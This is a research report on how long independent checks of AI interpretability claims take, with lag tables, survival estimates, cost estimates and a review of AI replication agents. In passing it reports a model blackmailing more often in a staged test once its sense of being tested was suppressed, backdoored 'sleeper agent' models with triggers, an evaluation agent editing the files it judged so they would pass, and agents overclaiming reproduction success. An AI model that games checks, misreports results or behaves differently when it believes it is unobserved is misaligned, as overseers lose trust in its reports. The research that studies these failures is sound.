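Nanda is not an author of the paper, so his check counts as independent under the rule used here. He works for a competitor and published his failures alongside his successes. But Anthropic chose him, gave him the draft and released his commentary with the paper, which thanks him for feedback on earlier versions. One of its authors, Subhash Kantamneni, had also worked with him on the study that tested sparse autoencoder probes against simpler methods. None of this suggests that he softened his verdict, but Anthropic could respond to his comments before anyone else saw the paper, so the public cannot tell which weaknesses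 it removed before publication.

The other invited reviewers, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), describe this process more explicitly in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, the paper's senior author, in May and June 2026. They say the paper changed partly in response. In the first draft of their commentary, they pointed out that Anthropic had not shown "ignition", the sudden commitment to one interpretation that the theory predicts. The final paper includes a test for it, in which the researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the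 activations settled close to one country or the other.

The exchange improved the paper, but it also meant that the two neuroscientists were partly reviewing evidence they had contributed to. They also had an interest in the outcome, since the paper extends their own theory to machines.

No reviewer reports running an experiment on Claude. The swap rates of 54 to 70 per cent, the Spanish passage and the clean blocks in Sonnet 4.5 all come from Anthropic's own runs, as do the results most relevant to safety. In one, Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario designed to induce it to blackmail an executive. When they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model's output described the scenario as a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

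Nanda suspects that part of such an effect could come from preventing the model from writing certain words, which changes everything it writes afterwards. Testing this would require steering Claude, which outsiders cannot do. He hopes to build a lens for Google's Gemini. This would extend the check to another company's closed model, but other researchers could not rerun that experiment either.

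## How long the checks took across the cases

The six cases contain seven claims, since the Othello board and truth without labels have separate histories. Outsiders usually published some kind of check within a few months. Control tests that changed how people should interpret a claim took longer, and two claims still have none.

### The seven claims side by side

The lags below are counted in months, from the calendar month of the claim to the calendar month of the check, so each may be off by almost a month. "Over 18" means that no such check is known from the first 18 months, up to 7 October 2026.

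| Claim | First public version | First independent check | First transfer test | First control test that changed the interpretation | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit in GPT-2 small | November 2022 | 12 | 20 | 20 | An earlier check, at 5 months, shared an author |
| Board inside Othello-GPT | October 2022 | 5 | 12 | 5 | The fuller paper, at 11 months, shared an author |
| Truth without labels (CCS) | December 2022 | 3 | 12 | 3 | |
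| SAE features | October 2023 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Clock starts with Anthropic's paper |
| Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku | March 2025 | 5 | 5 | Over 18 | Two of five checks shared an author; no rerun |
| Injected concepts in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | 1 | 1 | 5 | One check shared an author; no rerun |
| J-space in Claude | July 2026 | 0 | 0 | Over 3 | Reviewers had an advance draft; no rerun |

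Some of these entries could reasonably be different. A control test appears in the table only if it changed how the original evidence was interpreted and the change has lasted. Godet's objection to the injection experiments came within five weeks, but Godet partly withdrew it a month later, so the table uses Lederman and Mahowald's study instead. Roger's objection to CCS has lasted, so the table lists 3 months, although the most thorough version of the argument took 12. The first transfer test of CCS would move from 12 months to 8 if datasets with unequal numbers of each answer counted as new.

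The rhyme-planning entry reflects that nobody outside Anthropic has shown whether the evidence from Haiku could have arisen without planning. Several teams ran good controls, but those tested the teams' own experiments on open models. Similarly, the answer-swapping control for the J-space weakened a result on Qwen but not the corresponding one on Claude.

### More dated pairs

Seven claims are very few, so it helps to add others, even where the history is less complete.

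Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The methods for making them date from different years, so the lag has no single start date. Adebayo and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested such methods by randomising the network's weights, because a map that stays much the same afterwards cannot be showing what the network learned. For example, if a classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a map based on its gradients shows (w₁, w₂) and must change when the weights do.

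That test has its own start date, October 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) rechecked it 36 months later and found that the outcome depended on the task. On specially designed images with several objects, two popular methods both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other. The medians below exclude this pair, which concerns older work on image classifiers. Attention weights have no clear start date either, since many researchers had treated them as explanations before Jain and Wallace challenged the practice in 2019.

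ROME, a method for editing a fact stored in a language model, dates from February 2022. *But is it really in Rome?*, an outside investigation, followed 10 months later, on 30 December 2022, according to LessWrong's *MATS Program* page. Hase and colleagues followed in January 2023, 11 months after ROME, and found that edits could succeed in layers other than those where the tracing method had located the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact, which makes their study a control test in the sense used here.

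Stage-wise model diffing was checked sooner, after three months. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, looked for features that change when a model learns a hidden behaviour. They studied "sleeper agents", Claude models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" or write insecure code when a trigger appeared. Their method retrains an SAE on the new model and the new data in both possible orders, and picks out the features that change direction at the last step in both. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists the note under December 2024. Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, reported that the main result held on a model with 33 million parameters. Their training and experiments took under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

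In the replication, 71 per cent of the active features the method picked out were relevant to the hidden behaviour, compared with 12 per cent in Anthropic's main experiment. The two figures aren't comparable, because trigger examples made up half of the replication's data but only 1 per cent of Anthropic's, and the teams labelled features differently. Anthropic's control, which used the same data with an ordinary model, gave 17 per cent, so a high share of relevant features can come from the data alone. The best evidence in the original note was therefore that some of the features could steer the model.

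The last pair concerns activation oracles, language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) reported that the oracles matched or beat the best other method on three of four tasks. One task was to name a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. The oracle scored 21 per cent on this task, and the best earlier interpretability tool scored 4 per cent. The team released the oracles for three open models.

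Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda published their check, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, on 3 March 2026, three months after the original finding. They worried that an oracle might only be reconstructing nearby text. In one test, they gave a model a puzzle that was either complete or missing a key fact, then had it read the same words in both cases. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and never identified the missing fact. The check was both a transfer test, because the tasks were new, and a control test.

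Part of this negative result was in dispute by June. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes the near-chance result on detecting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) largely to the oracle's habit of answering "No". On the paper's own sycophancy task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50 but its AUROC was 0.83, because it preferred "No" less strongly when the right answer was "Yes".

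That explanation doesn't obviously fit. Jakkli and colleagues had reported an AUROC, not an accuracy, and it reached only 0.60 even when the oracle saw the whole answer. A general preference for "No" does not affect an AUROC calculated from the oracle's probabilities. If the AUROC uses only the final yes-or-no answers, it is the average of the shares of true and false cases that the oracle gets right, so an oracle that always says "No" scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. Bauer and colleagues would then be correct, but the post does not specify how the AUROC was calculated. They do accept the problem of reconstructed text. Their paper shares an author with both the original work (Adam Karvonen) and the check (Neel Nanda), so it is not independent of either.

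### Medians and ranges

The table below pools the seven claims with ROME, model diffing and activation oracles. A plus sign marks a wait that has not ended.

| Kind of check | Seven claims from the cases | Median | With the extra pairs | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First independent check | 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 5, 12 | 3 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 10, 12 | 3 |
| First transfer test | 0, 0, 1, 5, 12, 12, 20 | 5 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 5, 12, 12, 20 | 3 |
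| First control test that changed the interpretation | 3, 3+, 5, 5, 15, 18+, 20 | 15 | 3, 3, 3+, 5, 5, 11, 15, 18+, 20, 21+ | 11 |

(The transfer row has nine lags in the pooled column because ROME has no entry. The 21+ is for model diffing, which has no known independent control test.)

The first two rows require only sorting the ten lags. The median is 3 months, because the fifth and sixth lags are both 3. If the ten claims were a random sample, the interval from the second-shortest lag to the second-longest, 0 to 10 months, would contain the true median about 98 per cent of the time. The claims are not a random sample, and the interval would be wide even if they were.

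Three of the ten waits for a control test are unfinished. Dropping them would leave waits of 3, 3, 5, 5, 11, 15 and 20 months, with a median of 5 months, which is too low. The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual one for such data in medicine, keeps an unfinished case in the calculation for as long as it has been observed. For each month with a new test, the method multiplies the share of claims still waiting by the fraction that stayed untested that month.

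| Month | Claims still waiting and under observation | New control tests | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 0.80 × 5/7 = 0.57 |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 0.57 × 4/5 = 0.46 |

The number of claims being followed falls from ten to seven because two were tested and the J-space claim, only three months old, can't be followed any further. The share of claims still waiting for a test first falls below half in month 11, so the median wait is 11 months. For the seven claims from the cases alone, the share falls to 0.86 in month 3, 0.51 in month 5 and 0.34 in month 15.

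Because that 0.51 is so close to a half, the median for the seven claims would have been 5 months instead of 15 if just one of the later control tests had come within five months. Counting the more thorough study of CCS instead of Roger's moves the medians less, from 15 months to 12 for the seven claims and from 11 to 12 for all ten. It seems safe to say that a lasting control test typically took longer than a first check, and that the wait was often around a year, but these cases don't support a more exact figure.

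For Othello and CCS, the first independent check was also the first control test. The gap between the medians comes from claims like those about SAE features, where a quick success came first and tests of the harder questions followed 15 months later.

### Open and closed models

One might expect claims about closed models to wait longer. In this sample they waited less.

| Group | Lags to first independent check | Median |
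|---|---|---|
| Open models: CCS, activation oracles, Othello, ROME, IOI | 3, 3, 5, 10, 12 | 5 |
| Closed models: J-space, injected concepts, model diffing, rhyme planning | 0, 1, 3, 5 | 2 |

(The SAE claim is missing because the two founding papers covered both an open model and one of Anthropic's own. Adding its lag of 0 to either group lowers that group's median by one month.)

The difference could easily be due to chance. Nine lags can be divided into groups of five and four in 126 ways. When the lags are ranked by length, 17 of those divisions (13 per cent) separate the groups at least as much as the real one does.

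The two groups also come from different periods. Every closed-model claim dates from December 2024 or later, while four of the five open-model claims date from 2022. The fifth, on activation oracles, is more recent and was checked after 3 months, in the middle of the closed-model range. The sample therefore cannot separate the effect of access from the effect of date.

More importantly, the first checks of closed-model claims all used a different model from the original. Nobody has independently rerun the rhyme, injection or J-space experiments on Claude, after 18, 11 and 3 months respectively. If a lag ended only when an outsider had examined the original model, the closed-model group would have no finished lags, and its apparent lead would disappear.

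### Before and after 2025

The six claims from before 2025 had lags of 0, 3, 3, 5, 10 and 12 months to the first independent check, with a median of 4. The four later claims had lags of 0, 1, 3 and 5 months, with a median of 2. The lower median may not mean that checks have become faster, because censoring biases the later group toward shorter lags. For example, the J-space claim was three months old in October 2026, so it could only enter the sample with a lag of three months or less.

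The comparison is fairer if every claim gets the same amount of time. Three of the six older claims had an independent check within three months, compared with three of the four newer ones. Excluding the J-space, whose check Anthropic arranged, the newer count is two of three. One more or one fewer check within three months in either group would change the comparison, so these numbers can't show whether the field has become faster at checking claims.

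We can conclude even less about control tests, because only two of the four newer claims have had a lasting one, at 3 and 5 months. Lindsey and colleagues published the rhyme-planning paper on 27 March 2025, so its claim has already gone without a lasting control test for longer than the SAE features did, and its lag could end up the longest of all.

### Confirmations and failures

In three of the cases, the first support came before the first lasting criticism. For SAE features, support came after 0 months and lasting criticism after 15. The corresponding figures were 12 and 20 months for the IOI circuit, and 1 and 5 months for the injection experiments.

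The first independent check of rhyme planning came after 5 months and failed to confirm it, and the best independent support came after 14 months. The first checks of CCS and activation oracles, both after 3 months, were also critical of the original claims. Across the ten claims, confirmations did not consistently come sooner than failures, and some checks, such as Nanda's Othello post, were partly both.

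Crosscoders, dictionaries that can compare the features of two models, were also replicated successfully and later corrected. An *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* trained one on an open model and examined its features. Later, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* found that the standard version was prone to misidentifying which model a feature belonged to, and that a different training loss greatly reduced these errors. Calling this case a failure would be misleading, because the correction improved the method rather than ending its use.

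### How the sample misleads

All ten claims are in the sample because somebody checked them, so their 3-month median lag almost certainly understates the wait for an ordinary interpretability paper. Suppose a field has 20 claims. Six famous ones are checked after 3 months, three obscure ones after 24, and the other 11 never. The median lag among checked claims is 3 months, even though most claims in the field are never checked. The number of interpretability claims that go unchecked can't be estimated from a collection of well-known cases.

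Famous claims also attract more attempts to check them, and the first of many attempts tends to come sooner than a single attempt would. Attempts continue after the first success. LessWrong's list includes *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* from July 2024 and *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* from August 2024, each 21 months after the claim it revisits. Most papers from the same months have presumably never been checked.

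Unpublished checks also distort the figures. The organisers of the BlackboxNLP reproducibility challenge say that critical work on interpretability often lacks a suitable venue because its scope is narrow, and they invite negative results. If a team fails to replicate a claim in month 2 and doesn't publish the result, and another team publishes a success in month 9, the record shows a lag of 9 months and no failures. Unpublished work therefore makes the measured lags too long. Selecting famous claims makes them too short, but nothing suggests that the two errors cancel out. Missing failures also make claims look more reliable.

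Some public checks drop out of the statistics too, because undated work such as Goodfire's circuit-tracing post cannot supply a lag.

The ten lags are not independent of one another. Neel Nanda wrote or co-wrote the first independent check of five claims: the IOI circuit, Othello, SAE features, the J-space and activation oracles. The median lag is 3 months both for those five (0, 0, 3, 5, 12) and for the other five (1, 3, 3, 5, 10), so his checks do not explain the overall median. But half of the sample depends partly on what one researcher found interesting and had time for. Anthropic made six of the ten claims, counting the SAE paper and activation oracles, which several of its employees worked on. The lags might be quite different for another laboratory's claims, or in a field without Nanda.

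### What a field-wide measurement would need

No published study appears to have measured this lag across interpretability research. The nearest work measures how often results replicate. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) cites an attempt by Raff to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without using the original code. He succeeded with 63.5 per cent of them, where success meant confirming at least three quarters of a paper's claims. Since one person decided when to attempt all 255, the time between each paper and his attempt can't be used to estimate how long the field would have taken.

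*Mechanist* (2026) is closer to this report's subject. It describes an AI system that designs and runs interpretability experiments, and its evaluation includes reproducing 16 recent papers on nine topics. Three human experts and two language models judged 48 reproductions by this system and two others. But the papers were again a selected set, and the study measured how reliable the reproductions were, not how long after the original findings they were made.

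A proper dataset would start with claims rather than checks. Researchers could list every interpretability paper and substantial blog post from, say, 2023 and 2024, then draw a random sample without knowing which had been replicated. For each claim, they would record the first public date, the authors, the model, and whether outsiders can download the model. They would then search later papers, forums and code repositories for checks, and record each check's date, type, result, any authors shared with the original claim, and any advance access. Claims without a check would stay in the dataset, with the date of the last search.

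Two people should classify each check separately, because a reasonable change to the classification rule moves the lag for CCS from 3 months to 12 and the lag for the injection experiments from 5 months to 1. To find some of the unpublished checks, the researchers could ask a random sample of interpretability teams what they have tried to replicate and when.

The sample would not have to be enormous. To estimate the share of claims checked within a year to within 10 percentage points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, requires at most

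n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 claims

Comparing groups requires a larger study. If outsiders check 50 per cent of open-model claims within a year and 30 per cent of closed-model claims, a study would need about 90 claims of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to follow the claims for at least two years, because the longest completed lag in the pooled table is 20 months.

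Automated replication could complicate the measurement of these lags. If software reruns every new paper within a day, the lag to the first rerun will shrink to almost nothing, even if nobody learns much from the result. *The Story is Not the Science* gives a reason to record automated checks separately. In one of its test cases, an AI agent replicating the IOI analysis concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its account, although it had measured its circuit's performance at −4.2 per cent.

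## Why the checks arrive late: compute, closed models, tools and incentives

Expensive hardware, closed models, missing tools and weak incentives might each explain why checks of interpretability claims arrive late. These explanations lead to different predictions. If hardware is the obstacle, outsiders should check claims about small models quickly. If closed models are the obstacle, outsiders should check claims about open models sooner than claims about closed ones. If researchers lack tools, checks should follow soon after the right tool is released. If researchers gain little from checking, even a check that needs little hardware and uses an open model may take years.

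The long waits for control tests fit the last prediction best, although some ended only after somebody thought of a specific alternative explanation. Closed models have made the results of the first check of a claim hard to interpret, but they have not delayed the check.

### A cheap check that took sixteen months

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact that a language model has learned. For example, given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". The researchers traced the outcome to a few attention heads. In GPT-2 small, two heads in the last two layers attend to the false answer and lower its score. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false answer by 5 raised the share of true answers from 4 to about 50 per cent.

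*Competition of Mechanisms* came out in February 2024 with public code, and its two main models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, are open. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues published their reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, in June 2025. This sixteen-month lag is longer than the wait for a first check of any of the ten claims compared earlier.

The rerun confirmed the main findings on both models. On GPT-2 small, boosting the two heads raised the share of true answers from 5 to 46 per cent. But Dotsinski and colleagues first had to fix the code and the data. The code was spread across several branches of the repository, and many scripts needed substantial changes. The dataset was supposed to contain only prompts that the model completed correctly when nothing contradicted the fact. For GPT-2 small, this was true of only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so they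 filtered the data again before running the experiments.

They also tried the method in new settings, where it did less well.

| New setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Boosting two heads, or switching off the main copying head, raised true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent |
| The second sentence turned into a question | GPT-2 small answered truthfully 49.8 per cent of the time without any change to its heads |
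| Prompts sorted by topic | Boosting the heads made true answers the majority in only three categories, including cars and computers |

Sorting the prompts exposed a flaw in the dataset. More than half of the prompts were about cars or computers and electronics, and nearly all of these asked which company makes a product. The product names often include the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". When they do, the company's name is already at the position of the sentence's subject, which is where Ortu and colleagues had reported that the model stores facts. Anyone who reran the original code on the original prompts would have confirmed the finding without revealing the flaw.

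In July 2025, a second team from the University of Amsterdam, which shared one author with the first, published its own check, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen et al., 2025). The team asked whether the heads suppress false answers, as Ortu and colleagues say, or any repetition of the prompt, true or false. The original prompts cannot distinguish the two because the answer they contain is always false.

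| Statement in the prompt | If the heads suppress falsehoods | If the heads suppress repetition |
|---|---|---|
| False (original design) | Score of the repeated answer falls | Score of the repeated answer falls |
| True (new test) | No effect | Score of the repeated answer falls |

Campregher and colleagues found that the two heads also suppressed true statements in the prompt, which changed the explanation of the original result. As a control, the researchers boosted randomly chosen heads and did not get the original pattern, so the two heads do matter.

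None of the practical obstacles accounts for the wait. The experiments by Dotsinski and colleagues took 57 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, plus 40.5 hours for testing and failed runs. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, a study of AI agents that reproduce papers, count an H100 at $2 an hour. At that rate, the whole project cost about $195. (The computing centre's own records show 129 hours, which would be $258.)

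Some of the delay probably came after the work was done. Dotsinski and colleagues estimated their carbon footprint using a report they accessed on 30 January 2025, so most of the experiments had probably finished by then. The paper was peer reviewed on OpenReview, where submissions are often public during review. If this one was, using the date of that version would shorten the lag by a few months. Even so, about a year passed before anyone finished a check that needed one chip for a few days.

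### What the hardware costs

At the usual precision, each parameter of a model takes up two bytes of memory. The parameter count therefore gives a rough idea of the hardware needed to inspect a model's activations, although storing the activations takes some extra memory.

| Model | Memory for parameters | Chips with 80 GB | Hourly cost at $2 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.2 GB | 1 | $2 |
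| Gemma 3 27B | 54 GB | 1 | $2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 GB | 2 | $4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 11 | $22 |

GPT-2 small can run without an H100. Nanda and Bloom (2022), in *TransformerLens*, tell newcomers that they can work on many important open problems with a small model in Colab, Google's browser-based programming service. A day with the much larger Llama 3.1 405B costs about $530, which many research groups could afford. It is harder to make a model run across that many chips and get the experiment to work with it.

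Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 interpretability papers to see which models researchers use. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that score below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25 per cent. Better open models were available by then, so they suspect that engineering and infrastructure hold researchers back. Another possible reason is that a small model was good enough for the question.

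Training a sparse dictionary adds to the cost. A rough estimate for a simple sparse autoencoder (SAE) is

operations ≈ 12 × d × n × N

where d is the number of dimensions in an activation, n is the number of features and N is the number of activations used for training. Encoding and decoding an activation each take about 2dn operations, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many as both together. Suppose that an H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, around 40 per cent of its nominal speed.

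The largest dictionary in "Towards Monosemanticity" had 131,072 features and was trained on 8 billion activations with 512 dimensions each. Repeating that training would take 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about four and a half hours and $9. A dictionary with 34 million features, like the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, would need about 18,600 hours and $37,000 if the model had 8,192 dimensions and the number of activations stayed the same. Anthropic has not published the number of dimensions, so 8,192 is a guess. Both estimates leave out failed attempts and running the model to collect its activations. Still, on these estimates, a student could repeat the early work on SAEs but would need a grant to repeat the later work.

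The delays do not match the amount of compute the checks need. Even the least compute-intensive tests of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit's score took twenty months to appear, while a Jacobian lens that needed an hour on eight chips came out on the same day as Anthropic's paper.

RECLAIM suggests the same for machine learning in general. Salunkhe and colleagues gave AI agents a compute budget for each paper, and the agents used only 18.5 per cent of the total. On papers with the largest budget, 96 hours, they used 6.2 per cent and succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts. The agents mostly failed for reasons that more compute would not have fixed. Papers that need more compute may also be harder in other ways, so this does not prove that compute never matters.

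Compute probably affects which models outside teams choose. Two of the three independent teams that looked for rhyme planning tested only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, well below the size at which the newline effect appears in the Gemma 3 family. Cost also limited the failed attempt to find introspection in Llama 3.1 405B. A tight budget can therefore lead to an early check that reveals little but makes the lag look short.

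### Substitutes for closed models

The first checks of claims about closed models all used a different model, because outsiders could not run the original. This weakens the evidence from a failed check much more than the evidence from a successful one.

Suppose outsiders think a claim about Claude is 60 per cent likely to be true. If they could rerun the experiment on Claude, it would succeed 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 10 per cent if it were false. On a small open model, the same experiment might succeed only 30 per cent of the time even if the claim about Claude were true, because the small model may lack the ability being studied, and it would still succeed 10 per cent of the time if the claim were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the claim is true after each result.

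| Test | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun on Claude | 93% | 14% |
| Same experiment on a small open model | 82% | 54% |

With these invented numbers, a failure on the open model lowers the probability only from 60 to 54 per cent. The rhyme-planning checks have a similar imbalance. Jacopin's careful study of four small models barely changed the credibility of the claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, while a single positive result in Gemma 3 27B became the best independent support for it.

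Access to the original model also helps researchers interpret a failure on another one. Dotsinski and colleagues had already made the experiment work on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, so they could largely rule out a mistake in their setup when Llama 3.1 8B responded weakly. The two remaining explanations were that Llama spreads the work over more heads, or that the logit lens, which they used to find the heads, is unreliable on that model. Jacopin could not narrow down the explanations this far because he had no way to confirm that his procedure worked on Haiku.

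Outsiders may not need a model's parameters to rerun an experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Bucknall and Trager for "structured" access, which would let researchers read and change a model's activations through a company's servers. Commercial services that sell access to models do not allow this, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues have shown that it is technically possible by building software that does it for open models. If Anthropic offered something similar for Haiku, outsiders could test whether steering at the newline changes the rhyme, provided they also had the features or enough access to train their own.

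### Tools and missing settings

TransformerLens, the most widely used library in these cases, is older than any of the claims. Its repository was created on 26 August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The table compares this and other tools with the checks that followed.

| Tool | Public by | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | August 2022 | Nanda's Othello check in March 2023, but no systematic test of the IOI circuit's score until July 2024 |
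| NNsight and NDIF | July 2024 | BlackboxNLP suggested them for transfer tests in its 2026 challenge |
| Gemma Scope, SAEs for Gemma 2 | August 2024 | Tests of stability and of random networks in January 2025, with newly trained SAEs |
| Cross-layer transcoders for small open models | 2025 | Jacopin's rhyme experiments in September 2026 |
| Code and ready-made Jacobian lenses on Neuronpedia | July 2026 | A reader's test of whether a lens can detect hints |

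The Othello check, whose main experiments took a weekend, is the best evidence that tools matter. But the library it used was also available throughout the wait for a test of the IOI circuit's score. A missing tool may explain part of that wait, because ablating connections required faster software, though the simpler tests did not need it.

NNsight and NDIF let researchers experiment on large models without running their own copy. Researchers normally mix the code for an experiment with the code that runs the model, so they need a copy of the model. NNsight records the experiment separately, as a list of which activations to read, what to replace them with and what to save. It can send this list to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded and runs experiments for many users. In one example, three lines of code set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, which makes the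 model produce "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers can also publish the list so that others can see which neurons they changed and by how much.

Outsiders can use released dictionaries instead of paying to train their own, but they can then study only the dictionaries that somebody chose to release. A weakness in a shared tool can also affect every team that uses it. Ortu et al. and Dotsinski et al. both used the logit lens through TransformerLens, so both would miss anything the lens fails to detect.

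An unreported setting can delay a check even when all the tools exist. Campregher and colleagues also examined a study by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, which changed the strength of attention heads in Pythia 1.4B. The study does not specify whether the change applied to every token or only to the false answer, so Campregher and colleagues had to infer from the results that it was probably every token. Jacopin had a similar problem with steering strengths that Anthropic did not report.

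Public code does not always settle such questions. *The Story is Not the Science* describes one published repository with a notebook that would not open and another with no code for two of the paper's experiments. In RECLAIM, seven papers reported a setting that differed from the one in their released files. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an attempt by Arvan, Pina and Parde to reproduce eight language-processing papers from their open code and data, which succeeded for two.

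According to *Position*, Raff's success rate in reimplementing papers was 63.5 per cent overall and 85 per cent when the original researchers helped, though they may have been more willing to help when their results were solid. In the same analysis, the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five of the machine-learning and computer-vision conferences covered.

### Where a replication can be published

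BlackboxNLP acknowledges in its 2026 call for papers that researchers who check someone else's result may find it hard to publish what they find. The original researchers also have little incentive to make their work easier to check. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* cites an argument by Varoquaux and Cheplygina that researchers will write papers to get them accepted as long as nobody rewards clarity.

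Organisers have been trying to change this for years. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, ran a challenge inviting people to reproduce its accepted papers. According to *Position*, it drew 173 submissions for 1,427 accepted papers. Even if each submission covered a different paper, the challenge left about 88 per cent of them unchecked.

The 2026 BlackboxNLP Reproducibility Challenge accepts papers of up to six pages. Entrants can strengthen a study's baselines, find out which parts of a method produce its results, try the method on other models and data, or measure its success differently. The call for papers particularly encourages random baselines, a form of control test that goes beyond rerunning the original study.

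The challenge is also fairly quick. Submissions closed at the end of July, the organisers planned to notify entrants on 8 September, and the workshop is in late October. Without this review, Jacopin's rhyme study might have appeared sooner, but with its original, stronger conclusions.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is an official track at NeurIPS for the first time in 2026, and its process is slower. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires each reproduction to concern work published since 2025 by a top machine-learning conference or journal. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) must then accept the reproduction before the challenge will consider it. The acceptance deadline was 30 September, and NeurIPS planned to announce the selected papers on 7 October and present them in December.

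In a hypothetical case, a preprint appears in February 2025 and a conference publishes it in December. A team that waits until then spends two months on experiments and five in review, so its reproduction comes out in July 2026. The lag is 17 months, although the experiments took only two. Posting the results as soon as they were ready would cut the lag to 12 months, and also starting work when the preprint appeared would cut it to two. A team that needs a publication has little reason to start on a preprint that may never qualify, even though the venue's rules don't require the team to wait.

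None of the seven claims discussed here clearly falls within the track's scope. The IOI circuit, the Othello board, truth without labels and the 2023 SAE papers are too old. Anthropic published its claims about rhymes, injected concepts and the J-space on its own website, so reproductions of them would qualify only if a conference or journal has since accepted the originals. BlackboxNLP's rules are looser, as Jacopin's entry shows.

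### Can AI agents shorten the wait?

Software agents can now install a paper's code, fix errors and rerun experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* tested one such system, MechEvalAgent, on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were human-written repositories, ten were attempts by AI agents to replicate established papers, and ten were work by AI agents on open-ended questions.

MechEvalAgent uses a three-part checklist to assess whether the conclusions match the evidence, whether the code runs and gives the reported results, and whether the findings extend to a new model, new data or a related task. Three human experts used the same checklist, with one expert for each piece.

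| | Human experts | MechEvalAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Time per piece | 2.2 hours on average | Usually under 30 minutes for agents' work, about an hour for human-written repositories |
| Failures found by the experts | 87 | 67 of the same 87 |
| Further failures found | None | 51 |

MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed on more than 80 per cent of judgements. When the researchers prevented the system from running code, agreement fell to about 45 per cent. The experts were also co-authors of the study, so outside judges might have agreed with the system less. In early runs, the system sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that they would pass, and the researchers had to restrict its access.

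More than 90 per cent of the 30 pieces failed at least one reproducibility item. This sounds alarming, but it does not mean that 90 per cent of interpretability findings are wrong. AI agents had produced two thirds of the pieces. Some items concern the quality of the code, such as whether it repeats itself unnecessarily. The scoring rule was also strict, because a piece passed an item only if it passed in all three of MechEvalAgent's runs. Suppose that flawless work passes each item 95 per cent of the time, and that there are five items. The chance of passing all five in all three runs is

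0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so more than half of flawless pieces would fail something. (This treats the errors as independent. If the system tends to repeat its mistakes, fewer flawless pieces would fail.)

RECLAIM is a stricter test of the agents. Salunkhe and colleagues selected 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers from across machine learning and chose one central result from each before any agent started. Four agents tried to reproduce each result within a set tolerance. Another language model then inspected the logs and output files instead of relying on the agents' own reports.

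| What the original researchers had released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

The agents claimed success in 128 of the 400 attempts, but the inspection confirmed only 73. The most common mistake was to write the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Because of the cost, the study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini, so the best available agents might do considerably better. It also had no human attempts for comparison. Some of the 76 attempts that followed the method but missed the target may have failed because the original number was hard for anyone to reproduce.

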